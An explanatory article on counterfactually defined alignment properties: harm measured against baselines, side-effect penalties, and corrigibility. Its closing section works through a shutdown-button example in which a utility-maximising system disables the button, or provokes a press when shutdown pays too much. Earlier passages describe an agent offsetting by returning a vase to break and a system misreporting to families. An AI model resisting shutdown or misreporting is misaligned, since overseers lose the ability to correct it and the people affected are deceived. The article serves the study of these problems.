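# Counterfactually defined alignment properties and whether learned systems can represent them

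## What makes an alignment property counterfactual?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build, use and oversee them intend. Some of the properties it aims for can be seen in the record of what a system did, such as whether a program deleted a file. Others depend on something that never happened. Calling an action harmful usually means that someone would have been better off without it. A system is open to correction if it would have stopped when told to, even on occasions when nobody told it to. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, given what did happen. A property is counterfactual when its definition contains such a statement. Philosophers and statisticians have studied counterfactuals for decades, but it is a newer question whether AI systems that learn mostly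 from records of the actual world can grasp counterfactual properties and act on them.

### Two treatments with one recovery rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

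Both treatments have a recovery rate of 0.8. Under treatment 1, 60% of patients respond to the drug and half of the remaining 40% recover on their own, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The treatments differ in whether the patients who die would have lived without treatment. Everyone who dies under treatment 1 is someone the drug failed to help, who would have died without it too. Under treatment 2, deaths come from an allergy that is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered untreated, so half of those who die would have lived without the treatment. That is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10% of all patients treated.

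| Per 100 patients | Recover | Die, and would have died untreated | Die, but would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 10 | 10 |

Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. Hospital statistics give them no reason to, because the statistics contain only the sum of the last two columns, which is 20 deaths for either treatment. An autopsy might reveal the allergic reactions, but it could not show which of the 20 dead would have recovered without treatment.

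A fairly sharp test for whether a property is counterfactual is whether two cases can differ in it despite having the same action, circumstances and outcome. Suppose two patients both received treatment 2 and died. They can have identical charts even if the drug killed one who would otherwise have lived, while the other would have died of the disease anyway. A formula that uses only the action, the circumstances and the outcome can't distinguish them. Richens and colleagues call objectives built from such formulas factual. A system can pursue these objectives from data alone, without any model of what causes what. Survival rates, costs and the reward signals of ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) are all factual objectives.

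### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another. For example, a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurs. Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), concerns what happens if somebody acts, such as what sales will be if a shop doubles its price. Old sales data do not settle this, since the price may have risen in the past under different market conditions. Counterfactual questions concern a case whose outcome is already known, such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache. Pearl writes them as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would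 have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

The levels can give contradictory impressions of the same drug. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an artificial population in which a quarter of people are naturally resistant to a disease. Most resistant people have high blood pressure, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people with that symptom. The drug helps resistant people and harms everyone else.

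In observational data from this population, 74% of patients who took the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. If everyone were given the drug, however, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one were. The drug looked good because doctors were giving it to the patients most likely to live. The counterfactual question is whether the drug would have saved the patients who went without it and died. It would have saved about 2% of them, according to the mechanisms that Bareinboim and colleagues specified. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that no conceivable experiment could sample these outcomes, since nobody can revive the patients and give them the drug.

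Experiments can test some counterfactuals, so the barrier is not absolute. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) completely characterises the counterfactuals whose probabilities can be determined from physical experiments. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes counterfactual randomisation, a technique from Raghavan and Bareinboim in which the experimenter changes the value that one downstream mechanism receives while the others still receive the original. For instance, an employer could randomise the name a recruiter sees on an application without changing anything in the applicant's past.

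A trial cannot determine the harm done by treatment 2, because that harm depends on what would happen to the same person both with and without the drug. In a trial comparing treatment 2 with no treatment, 80% of the treated group and 50% of the untreated group would recover. The allergy kills 20% of treated patients, and these results are consistent with all, some or none of them surviving without the drug, so the
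 harm could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. The figure of 10% requires the further assumption that allergy and natural recovery are independent. Treatment 1 would produce the same trial results and therefore the same range. The trial does not show how the two outcomes are paired within each patient, and *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) recasts Pearl's levels in these terms, as a move from the separate distributions of outcomes to their joint distribution.

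Statisticians often close the gap by assuming monotonicity, which means that the treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) describes this as "no harm" and lists it with the assumptions an analyst can make, separately from the possible trials. The assumption is reasonable for many purposes, but it can't help someone find out whether a drug harms people, because it already rules out harm.

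### Abduction, intervention, prediction

Calculating a counterfactual requires a structural causal model. The model describes a system in four parts: the variables of interest, a set of unobserved background factors, a function for each variable that determines its value from its causes and the background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. An intervention replaces one function with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged.

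Richens and colleagues give such a model for the two treatments. Each patient has three independent background factors. With probability 0.5 the patient is robust, meaning able to survive the disease unaided; with probability 0.4 the patient is resistant to treatment 1; with probability 0.2 the patient is allergic to treatment 2. The function for recovery is then:

- with no treatment, the patient recovers if robust;
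- with treatment 1, the patient recovers if robust or not resistant;
- with treatment 2, the patient recovers if not allergic.

Suppose a patient died after treatment 1, and we want to know whether she would have lived without it. The calculation takes three steps. First, we infer the background factors from what happened (abduction). Since she died under treatment 1, she was resistant and not robust. Second, we set the treatment to none and keep those factors fixed (intervention). Third, we run the functions forward (prediction). She dies because she was not robust, so the probability that she would have lived is zero.

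If a patient died after treatment 2, we can infer by abduction that he had an allergy, but the probability that he was robust stays at 50%. With the treatment set to none, he lives if he is robust, so the probability that he would have lived is also 50%. Multiplying this by the 20% who die gives the 10% in the table.

Abduction separates this from an interventional question. Someone who skipped it and asked only how untreated patients generally fare would answer "50%" for both patients who died. That answer happens to be correct for the man who took treatment 2, but it is wrong for the woman who took treatment 1, because her death is evidence about what sort of patient she was.

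The method is only as good as the structural causal model it uses, and trials can't fully determine that model. Many models predict the same results for every experiment but different counterfactual outcomes for individuals. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) offers a procedure for separating the interventional part of a model, which data can typically test, from the counterfactual part, which it calls "arbitrary and unfalsifiable" and which the analyst must choose. "Arbitrary" may be too strong for medicine, where knowledge of how an allergy works can favour one model over another, but that knowledge has to come from a source other than the outcome data.

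### Closest possible worlds

Before structural models existed, philosophers already had an account of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactuals*, 2019). On their view, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in the closest possible worlds where A holds, a possible world being a complete way things might have gone. To ask whether the patient would have lived untreated is to consider worlds as much like ours as possible except that the doctor withheld the drug. But any two worlds are alike in some respects and different in others, so the account needs a way to judge overall similarity. Lewis at first relied on our everyday sense of it. Kit Fine objected that if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war, yet a world where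 he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles seems far more like ours than a world in ruins does. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for similarity. Avoiding large violations of natural law matters most, then exact match with actual facts over as much of space and time as possible, then avoiding small violations, while approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. On this ranking the war world is closer to ours, because the short circuit requires an extra small violation of law and adds only approximate resemblance. Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* presents several counterexamples to Lewis's ranking.

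Suppose you decline to bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. Most people agree that if you had bet, you would have won, which means holding fixed a toss that came after your decision. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such examples. A structural causal model treats the toss as a background factor, recovers it by abduction and holds it fixed. But the toss is a background factor only because the modeller made it one. The modeller still has to judge which facts to carry over, but does so by choosing variables and functions instead of ranking worlds, which makes the judgement easier to inspect and calculate with. The two accounts are closer than their vocabularies suggest. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) proves that, for models without causal loops and a matching class of closest-world structures, exactly the same formulas are valid in a standard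 formal language for counterfactuals.

### Four targets

Four properties that people want from AI systems, or want them to avoid, have this form.

- Harm: an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the system not taken it.
- Corrigibility: a system is corrigible if it would have accepted correction or shutdown whenever its overseer (the person or body entitled to instruct and correct it) had decided on one, without preventing that decision, provoking it or manipulating those who make it.
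- Non-manipulation: a system refrains from manipulating a person if it leaves her choosing as she would have chosen without its interference.
- The overseer's wishes: a system defers to its overseer if it does what she would have wanted had she considered the case.

Each sentence leaves something undefined. "Had the system not taken it" leaves unspecified what the system would have done instead, and the verdict can depend on that alternative, called the baseline. "Interference" has to be defined so that it excludes honest advice, which also changes what people choose.

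In the medical example, the unobserved facts are in the patient's body, while for manipulation and the overseer's wishes they are in somebody's mind. Corrigibility depends largely on the system itself, which makes it easier to test than the medical case. Doctors cannot treat a dead patient again, but engineers can restore a program from a saved copy, issue the correction that nobody issued the first time, and observe the response. However, they cannot restore the rest of the situation, including the people involved.

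### Three senses of "represent"

Whether an AI system can represent such a property depends on what "represent" means. It can mean that the system answers questions about the property correctly, that it has an internal state that tracks the property, or that its choices depend on the property.

Correct answers are the easiest of these to check and also the easiest to misread. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, point out that many test questions use counterfactual wording but require no abduction. One of their programs draws a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8 and takes an input x. If x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5 and x × r otherwise; if x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. If a run with x = 10 returned −6, working out what the same run would have returned with x = 20 requires first inferring that r was 4, then calculating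 20 + 4 = 24. If the question stated that r was 4, running the program with x = 20 would be enough. The two versions could otherwise have the same wording, including "would have", but a correct answer to the easier one does not show that a system can answer the harder one.

Whether a system tracks a property depends on its internal states. On one account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Cohen and Meskin, a state carries the information that a thing has some property if the state would not have occurred had the thing lacked it. The standard for tracking a counterfactual is therefore itself a counterfactual. Suppose a medical system has an internal signal that switches on for every death after treatment 2. The signal does not track harm in this sense, because it would also have switched on for a patient who was about to die of the disease anyway. Being able to represent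 the right state is not enough either. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that a suitable class of neural networks can express any structural causal model, but that fitting such a network to observed data does not in general produce the right one.

A system can answer correctly and track harm internally while its choices ignore it. The harm-averse decision-maker that Richens and colleagues propose subtracts a penalty for expected harm from the value of each action, with the size of the penalty set by a number, λ. At λ = 0, the system may still calculate harm perfectly and report that, for every hundred patients, treatment 2 kills ten who would otherwise have lived, yet have no preference between the two treatments. A system's answers can also contradict what it tracks internally. If its training rewarded reassurance, it might track which patients would have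 survived and still tell families that nothing could have been done.

A system can make good choices without anything in it tracking harm. For example, a prescribing system with a fixed rule against treatment 2 chooses exactly as a harm-averse doctor would in the original population. But suppose the disease changes so that nobody survives it untreated, and treatment 1 saves 60% of patients while treatment 2 saves 80%. Treatment 2 then no longer kills anyone who would have lived untreated. The doctor would switch to treatment 2, but the system would keep prescribing treatment 1, and 20 more patients in every 100 would die.

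Counterfactual grounding means that answers or choices change when the relevant counterfactual changes, but not when only the wording does. The doctor has it, while the rule relies on surface matching, which means getting the right result from a feature that usually accompanies it. Here that feature was the name of the drug, and the difference could not be seen from the prescriptions alone until the disease changed.

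## What is harm measured against?

Someone who calls treatment 2 harmful is comparing it with no treatment. A doctor could also compare it with treatment 1, or with whatever the hospital's guidelines recommend, and might reach a different conclusion. The definitions of harm that researchers have tried to build into AI systems all need a baseline, or something that serves the same purpose, and much of the disagreement is over how to choose it.

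### A formula for harm

The most widely accepted definition in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, whose defenders include Joel Feinberg and Justin Klocksiem. An action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it, and it benefits her if she would have been worse off. Richens and colleagues turn this account into a number. In place of "had nobody performed it" they put a specific default action, ā. They measure how well off a person is with a utility function, U, which describes that person's preferences and not the system's. The harm done by action a in circumstances x with outcome y is then:

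h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced. The first factor is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given what actually happened. Calculating it requires abduction. The second factor is how much better off the person would have been, or zero if she would not have been better off. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit.

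Suppose survival has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0 and the default is no treatment. The man who died after treatment 2 had a 50% chance of surviving without treatment, so the harm to him is 0.5. The harm to the woman who died after treatment 1 is zero.

Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives an action's expected harm. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected utility of an action, minus that of the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Both treatments raise the number of survivors per 100 patients from 50 to 80. Treatment 1 saves 30 people and kills nobody, while treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10. An agent that maximises expected utility responds only to the difference between expected benefit and expected harm, which is 30 for both treatments.

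The harm-averse agent of Richens and colleagues maximises the expected value of the harm-penalised utility V = U − λh. It accepts one extra unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit. At λ = 1, for example, it must save at least two additional lives for each additional death it causes.

### An assistant that cancels a good investment

Richens and colleagues use an investment example to show how harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. Alice has put $80 into the stock market, and her return follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

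An assistant that maximises the expected return chooses K = 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

The standard remedy in finance is to subtract a penalty proportional to the variance of the return. Multiplying the investment by K then scores 100K − 10,000K²λ, which peaks at 1/(4λ) when K = 1/(200λ). The clever trade scores 110 − 10,000λ and cancelling scores 80. When λ is below 0.003125, the assistant multiplies the investment by at least 1.6, and when λ is above that, it cancels. It never chooses the clever trade, which would make Alice $10 richer however the market moves, because the variance includes market swings the assistant did not cause. Cancelling harms her whenever the market would have paid more than $80, which is about 58% of the time.

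The clever trade can't leave Alice worse off than the default, so a harm-averse assistant scores it at 110 for every λ and never cancels. But the assistant only stops gambling when the penalty is heavy. Multiplying by 20 raises the expected return by $1,900 and has an expected harm of only about $158, so it remains the best option until λ reaches about 11.9.

### Why every factual objective fails somewhere

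Richens and colleagues prove that no factual objective can guarantee the same behaviour in all conditions. In the medical example, the proof covers fixes such as counting a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, or training the system on feedback from doctors who dislike treatment 2. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. By their Theorem 4, for any factual objective there is a distribution shift (a difference between training conditions and conditions of use) after which the objective favours strictly harmful actions, even if the system retrains in the new conditions.

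The proof constructs situations that produce the same data but differ in harm. Suppose that half of patients recover untreated, half recover on drug A and half recover on drug B. For every 100 patients, drug B kills 25 who would have lived untreated and saves 25 who would have died. In a harsh world, drug A kills 40 and saves 40. In a mild world, it kills 10 and saves 10. The outcome records are identical in both worlds, so a factual objective ranks the drugs the same way in each, and retraining on the same records does not change that. Ranking drug A higher causes needless harm in the harsh world, and ranking drug B higher causes needless harm in the mild one.

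The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The outcome matters to the person. For the default and at least two other actions, the best result of any one of them is better than the worst result of any other.
- There is a definite utility function and a definite default action.
- One agent takes one action, and no unobserved factor influences both the action and the outcome.
- The shift changes only how actions and circumstances produce outcomes, while the objective stays the same.

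These conditions are fairly mild, but the theorem establishes only that a bad shift exists. It does not estimate how likely a system in use is to encounter one or how much harm would follow. The proof also relies on a choice between two actions other than the default. An objective that rewarded only the default action would never cause harm by this definition, but it would have little practical use.

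Richens and colleagues also prove that maximising harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful, in any environment, for any λ above zero. The proof assumes the agent knows the true structural causal model. An agent with only outcome records could not tell the harsh world from the mild one, whatever its objective. A counterfactual objective therefore removes one obstacle to avoiding harm, but the agent must still learn the right model. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the greatest harm consistent with the data. But the trial results put that bound at 20% for both treatments, so an agent that used it would again be indifferent between them.

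### Tests on medical data and expert judgements

Richens and colleagues applied their formula to aripiprazole, a drug for schizoaffective patients, using a dose-response model that other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. The default was a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and a harm-averse agent with λ = 100 chose 17.3 mg. Compared with the 19.3 mg dose, a lower dose that gave up 2% of the treatment effect cut expected harm by 90%, and one that gave up 0.2% cut it by half.

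The size of these savings depends partly on an assumption that no trial can check for an individual. The calculation assumes that a patient's background factors would be the same at either dose, so most of the random variation cancels out. The example also includes a distribution shift of the kind Theorem 4 guarantees. In the original model, higher doses make outcomes more variable, so an agent that penalises variance picks a lower and less harmful dose. Richens and colleagues then suppose that untreated patients' outcomes vary widely and that the drug reduces this variation. The agent now picks a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the one with the greatest average effect.

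In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) extend the penalty to treatments that continue for years. They subtract a penalty, β, times the harm rate from each outcome. The harm rate is the probability that a patient with the same recorded characteristics would have done better on a reference treatment. They tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with monthly measurements over 60 months. The reference was one of four groups of drug combinations, so "harm" here means doing worse than on that group of drugs, not worse than on no drugs.

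| Treatment policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Penalises harm, β = 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Penalises harm, β = 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |
| Historical treatment | 3.345 | 0.383 |

With the heavier penalty, harm fell by about three quarters and the average outcome fell by 16%, a much larger loss than in the aripiprazole example. These figures assume that a patient's outcomes on two different treatments are uncorrelated given their recorded characteristics. The data can't confirm this, so Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with correlations of 0.5 and 1, and the harm rate of their method stayed between 0.065 and 0.130. The harm rates of the other policies are identical at all three correlations, although the formula makes them depend on the correlation. The evaluation may have used the same correlation each time, in which case the repeated analysis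 tested how the correlation affects the learned policy but not how it affects the harm estimates.

The baseline can also be a person working without the system. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies tools that help an expert classify a case by giving her a shortlist of answers, from which she must choose. Such shortlists can raise average accuracy, but they cause harm when they leave out the right answer and the expert would have found it on her own. Measuring this harm under the definition of Richens and colleagues would require deploying the tool and then working out what the expert would have answered without it. Straitouri and colleagues instead start from the expert's unaided answers and work out what she would have answered with the tool, which lets them estimate the harm before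 anyone uses the tool.

One method for limiting the harm that shortlists do to experts' decisions assumes that an expert who picks the right answer from a long list would also have picked it from any shorter list that contained it. Under this assumption, a shortlist does harm exactly when the expert was right unaided and the list omits her answer, so records of unaided answers are enough to count those cases. No experiment can verify the assumption, because it concerns what the same person would have done with two different lists. A weaker assumption about average success rates is testable and gives upper and lower bounds on the harm. The designer sets a limit on average harm, and the method finds settings that stay within it. Data from two studies with human participants showed a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

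### Heart attacks, golf clubs and thieves

Many philosophers doubt that the comparative account is right. Ben Bradley called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and said we should replace it with better-behaved ones. Two of his objections have shaped the formal work.

Preemption is one problem for the comparative account of harm. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The comparative account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which seems wrong.

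The other objection is that the account confuses harming someone with failing to benefit him. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him.

Richens and colleagues answer the golf club objection by choosing a default that fits the situation. Batman owes Robin nothing, so the default is to give nothing, and keeping the clubs causes no harm relative to that default. If Batman were a shop assistant and Robin had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would be harmful.

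To handle preemption, they use path-specific harm, which counts only some of the routes by which an action affects a person. In Batman's case, we imagine that he had no heart attack but hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. He survives in that scenario, so the heart attack harmed him.

Two cases that Richens and colleagues discuss show how hard it is to decide which routes to count. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief from stealing $2. In the other, Bob's captor is about to torture him to death, and a distant onlooker who cannot stop it shoots Bob to spare him the pain. Intuitively, the thief harmed Bob and the onlooker did not, yet the same causal model describes both cases, with only the names of the variables changed. Richens and colleagues conclude that we are asking about direct harm in the theft and total harm in the shooting. If so, even a system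 with a perfect causal model of both cases could not work out the verdicts unless somebody also specified which kind of harm matters.

Other philosophers have tried to define harm without the comparison. Matthew Hanser's event-based account treats harm as losing some quantity of a basic good, such as health, or being prevented from gaining it. Richens and colleagues object that this does not attribute the loss to anyone, so it would not distinguish deaths caused by a doctor from deaths caused by the disease, which is the distinction that matters in choosing between the two treatments. Elizabeth Harman's account counts causing someone a bad state, such as pain or disability, as harm. But stealing half of a lottery winner's jackpot seems harmful, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad state.

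### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, keep the comparison but replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. On their definition, an action harms someone if her utility ends up below the default and taking the action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. They use Halpern's definition of causation, developed for cases like Batman's, which lets us hold any set of other facts at their actual values while we imagine the alternative. The harm is "strict" if the alternative would not in reality have led to something even worse.

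Their main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead. Its designers allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is 8 seconds away, so the car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured. If it had done nothing, his injuries would have been much worse. Suppose his utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, and that the default utility is 1. Then the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob argues that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him was an option, the car did strictly harm him. In the formula of Richens and colleagues, the same dispute can be treated as a choice of default action. The harm is 0 if the default was to do nothing and 0.5 if it was to alert Bob.

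Beckers and colleagues have two main criticisms of the earlier definition. The first is that it misses harm caused by the default action. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction, the formula gives zero harm, because the natural default is the guideline treatment and the treatment is being compared with itself. The second is that modellers can choose which causal routes to count, which gives them too much freedom to obtain whatever verdict seems right.

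Richens and colleagues reply that the default is a point of comparison, not necessarily what the doctor ought to have done. Anyone who wants to know whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with no drug. They defend the choice of routes as normal practice in causal analysis, where researchers also specify which effects they want to measure. This describes the practice fairly, but the analyst is still free to choose the routes, and a company assessing its own system would have an incentive to use that freedom.

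They also offer counterexamples to the rival definition. In one, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. Had the officer tried to save him, a different sharpshooter would have killed him instead. The rival definition still implies that the officer harmed the soldier, because it allows us to imagine the rescue while holding fixed the fact that the other sharpshooter did not fire. The quantitative version also considers every alternative action, so it counts treatment 1 as harmful because some patients who die after treatment 1 would have lived on treatment 2.

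The two approaches also differ in practice. Checking every alternative and every set of facts to hold fixed soon becomes infeasible as the number of variables grows. Beckers and colleagues expect real disputes about harm to involve only a few variables. That may be true in a courtroom, but even the aripiprazole model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes. The default-action formula is easier to use for training a system. A default utility helps when judging a single accident afterwards, because no one has to decide what the system should have done instead before asking whether anyone was harmed. It can also vary with local expectations. Beckers and colleagues suggest that withholding a tip harms an American waiter, who relies on tips, but not a waiter in a European country where nobody expects one.

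### When the baseline moves

Medical baselines change as new drugs become standard. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example in which these changes form a cycle. It ranks six outcomes for tuberculosis patients from worst to best: death, extensively drug-resistant disease, multidrug-resistant disease, latent disease, cure with side effects, and cure without them.

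| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die | 5/6 have latent disease |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 have extensively drug-resistant disease | 1/2 cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 have multidrug-resistant disease | 1/6 cured without side effects |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off and at most half worse off. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. If a hospital switched treatments whenever the new one helped at least as many patients as it harmed, relative to the current treatment, it could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave between two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off than no treatment.

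Sawant and Stensrud instead recommend an "interventionist" definition, under which a treatment is harmful only if it yields lower average utility than standard care. Trials can measure this, and given an agreed utility function, it always produces a consistent ranking. But it implies that treatment 2 is harmless compared with no treatment, since 80 survivors are better than 50, so it loses the distinction that motivated the counterfactual definition.

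The circle arises because the hospital counts how many patients are worse off, ignores by how much, and changes the baseline at each step. Against a single fixed default, harm-penalised utility gives each treatment one score, and such scores can't form a circle. A moving default can also favour whichever treatment is already standard. If the six outcomes have utilities from 1 to 6, all three treatments average 3.5, so any switch brings as much expected harm as expected benefit, and a harm-averse agent would not switch.

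Researchers also disagree about whether decisions need a counterfactual measure of harm at all. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argued that counterfactual analysis is vital for good policy, and gave an example in which only that analysis seemed to detect a harmful treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the comparison was uneven because only the counterfactual analysis had used the available non-experimental data. They prove that under Mueller and Pearl's assumptions, counterfactual and non-counterfactual analyses always agree on whether a treatment is harmful.

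When the outcome is life or death and every life counts equally, the approaches lead to the same decisions, because a treatment saves more people than it kills exactly when it raises the survival rate. They can lead to different decisions when λ is above zero, which means that causing a death counts as worse than failing to prevent one. The case for building counterfactual harm into a system therefore rests partly on a moral judgement that data cannot settle.

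### Sushi, vases and doing nothing

A system often has no utility function for the people it might affect. A robot carrying a box across a room, for example, has no measure of how much the owner values a vase in its path. Researchers studying side effects therefore measure changes to the environment instead of losses to a person. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives an agent its ordinary reward minus a penalty, β × d, where d is the distance between the current state and a baseline state. The penalty should outweigh the few seconds saved by walking through a vase, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

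The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. In one small simulated environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent tries to reach a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. Measuring harm against that state therefore gives the agent an incentive to take the dish off the belt, although the meal has nothing to do with its task.

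The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Now suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. Its best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward, then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and it occurs whenever the penalty for the rescue is above zero.

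The harm formula would not reward offsetting, because it counts only losses, but with the same baseline it would not penalise offsetting either. The preemption problem arises again if a system saves a dying patient and then kills him. Compared with never having acted, the system would have caused no harm, because the patient would have died anyway.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Under this baseline, putting the vase back on the belt should count as worse than leaving it on the floor. But comparing only the current states misses the damage, because the vase is still intact when the agent puts it back, and by the time it breaks, the comparison state also has a vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both states forward, with the agent doing nothing in either, and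 compare what happens along the way.

The measure of deviation matters too. An obvious choice is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But breaking one vase makes that impossible, and so does breaking a hundred, so an agent that has broken one pays nothing extra for the rest. Relative reachability measures lost options instead:

d = (1/N) Σ max{0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s)}

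The sum runs over all N possible states s, and R(x, s) is how easily the agent can get from x to s. It ranges from 0 if s is impossible to reach to 1 if the agent is already there. Pushing a box into a corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else, so it is penalized more than pushing the box along a wall.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. The penalty is the average change in how much reward the agent could obtain under each function. Increases count as well as decreases, so the agent is also penalized for becoming able to do more. The auxiliary rewards don't have to describe anything that people value. In the simple environments of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), agents avoided side effects even when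 the researchers chose the rewards at random.

In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both avoided interference, offsetting and insensitivity to the amount of damage when used with the stepwise baseline. The tests used tiny grid worlds, where a program can calculate exactly what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers.

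Doing nothing can be an unsafe baseline, even with a good measure. If Bob's car had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car within 8 seconds, so a penalty for departing from inaction would have discouraged it from steering away.

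## Which counterfactuals does corrigibility depend on?

Bob's complaint against the car was that it gave him no chance to take over. Designers who doubt their own definition of harm have a similar concern: they want someone to be able to stop a system, or change its goals, when it goes wrong. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four conditions that a corrigible system must meet:

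- The system tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

They then studied a smaller problem, a system with a shutdown button. Its utility function should make it shut down if somebody presses the button, give it no reason to prevent or cause a press, and make it build other systems only if they obey the button too. Otherwise, the system should pursue its task.

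A system may run for years without anyone pressing its shutdown button. During that time, only the requirement about the task applies to its actual behavior. The other requirements concern what it would do after a press, what it would do if it could prevent or cause one, and how machines it has not yet built would behave. Two systems can therefore have identical records even though one would have shut down when told to and the other would have tried to prevent it.

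### Paying a system to accept shutdown

Suppose a system gets a utility of 10 from completing its task and 0 from being shut down. There is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and disabling the button reduces the system's utility by 1. If the system leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it disables the button, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so a system that simply maximises expected utility will disable it.

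An obvious remedy is to give the system extra utility whenever someone presses the button, but the amount has to be right. The table shows the expected utility of each option, assuming that provoking a press also lowers utility by 1.

| Action | No payment | 10 after a press | 20 after a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Disable it | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | −1 | 9 | 19 |

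Soares and colleagues prove in general that a system has a reason to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if shutdown yields too little utility, and a reason to cause a press if shutdown yields too much. In the second case, a system that could not reach its own button might do damage so that somebody would press it.

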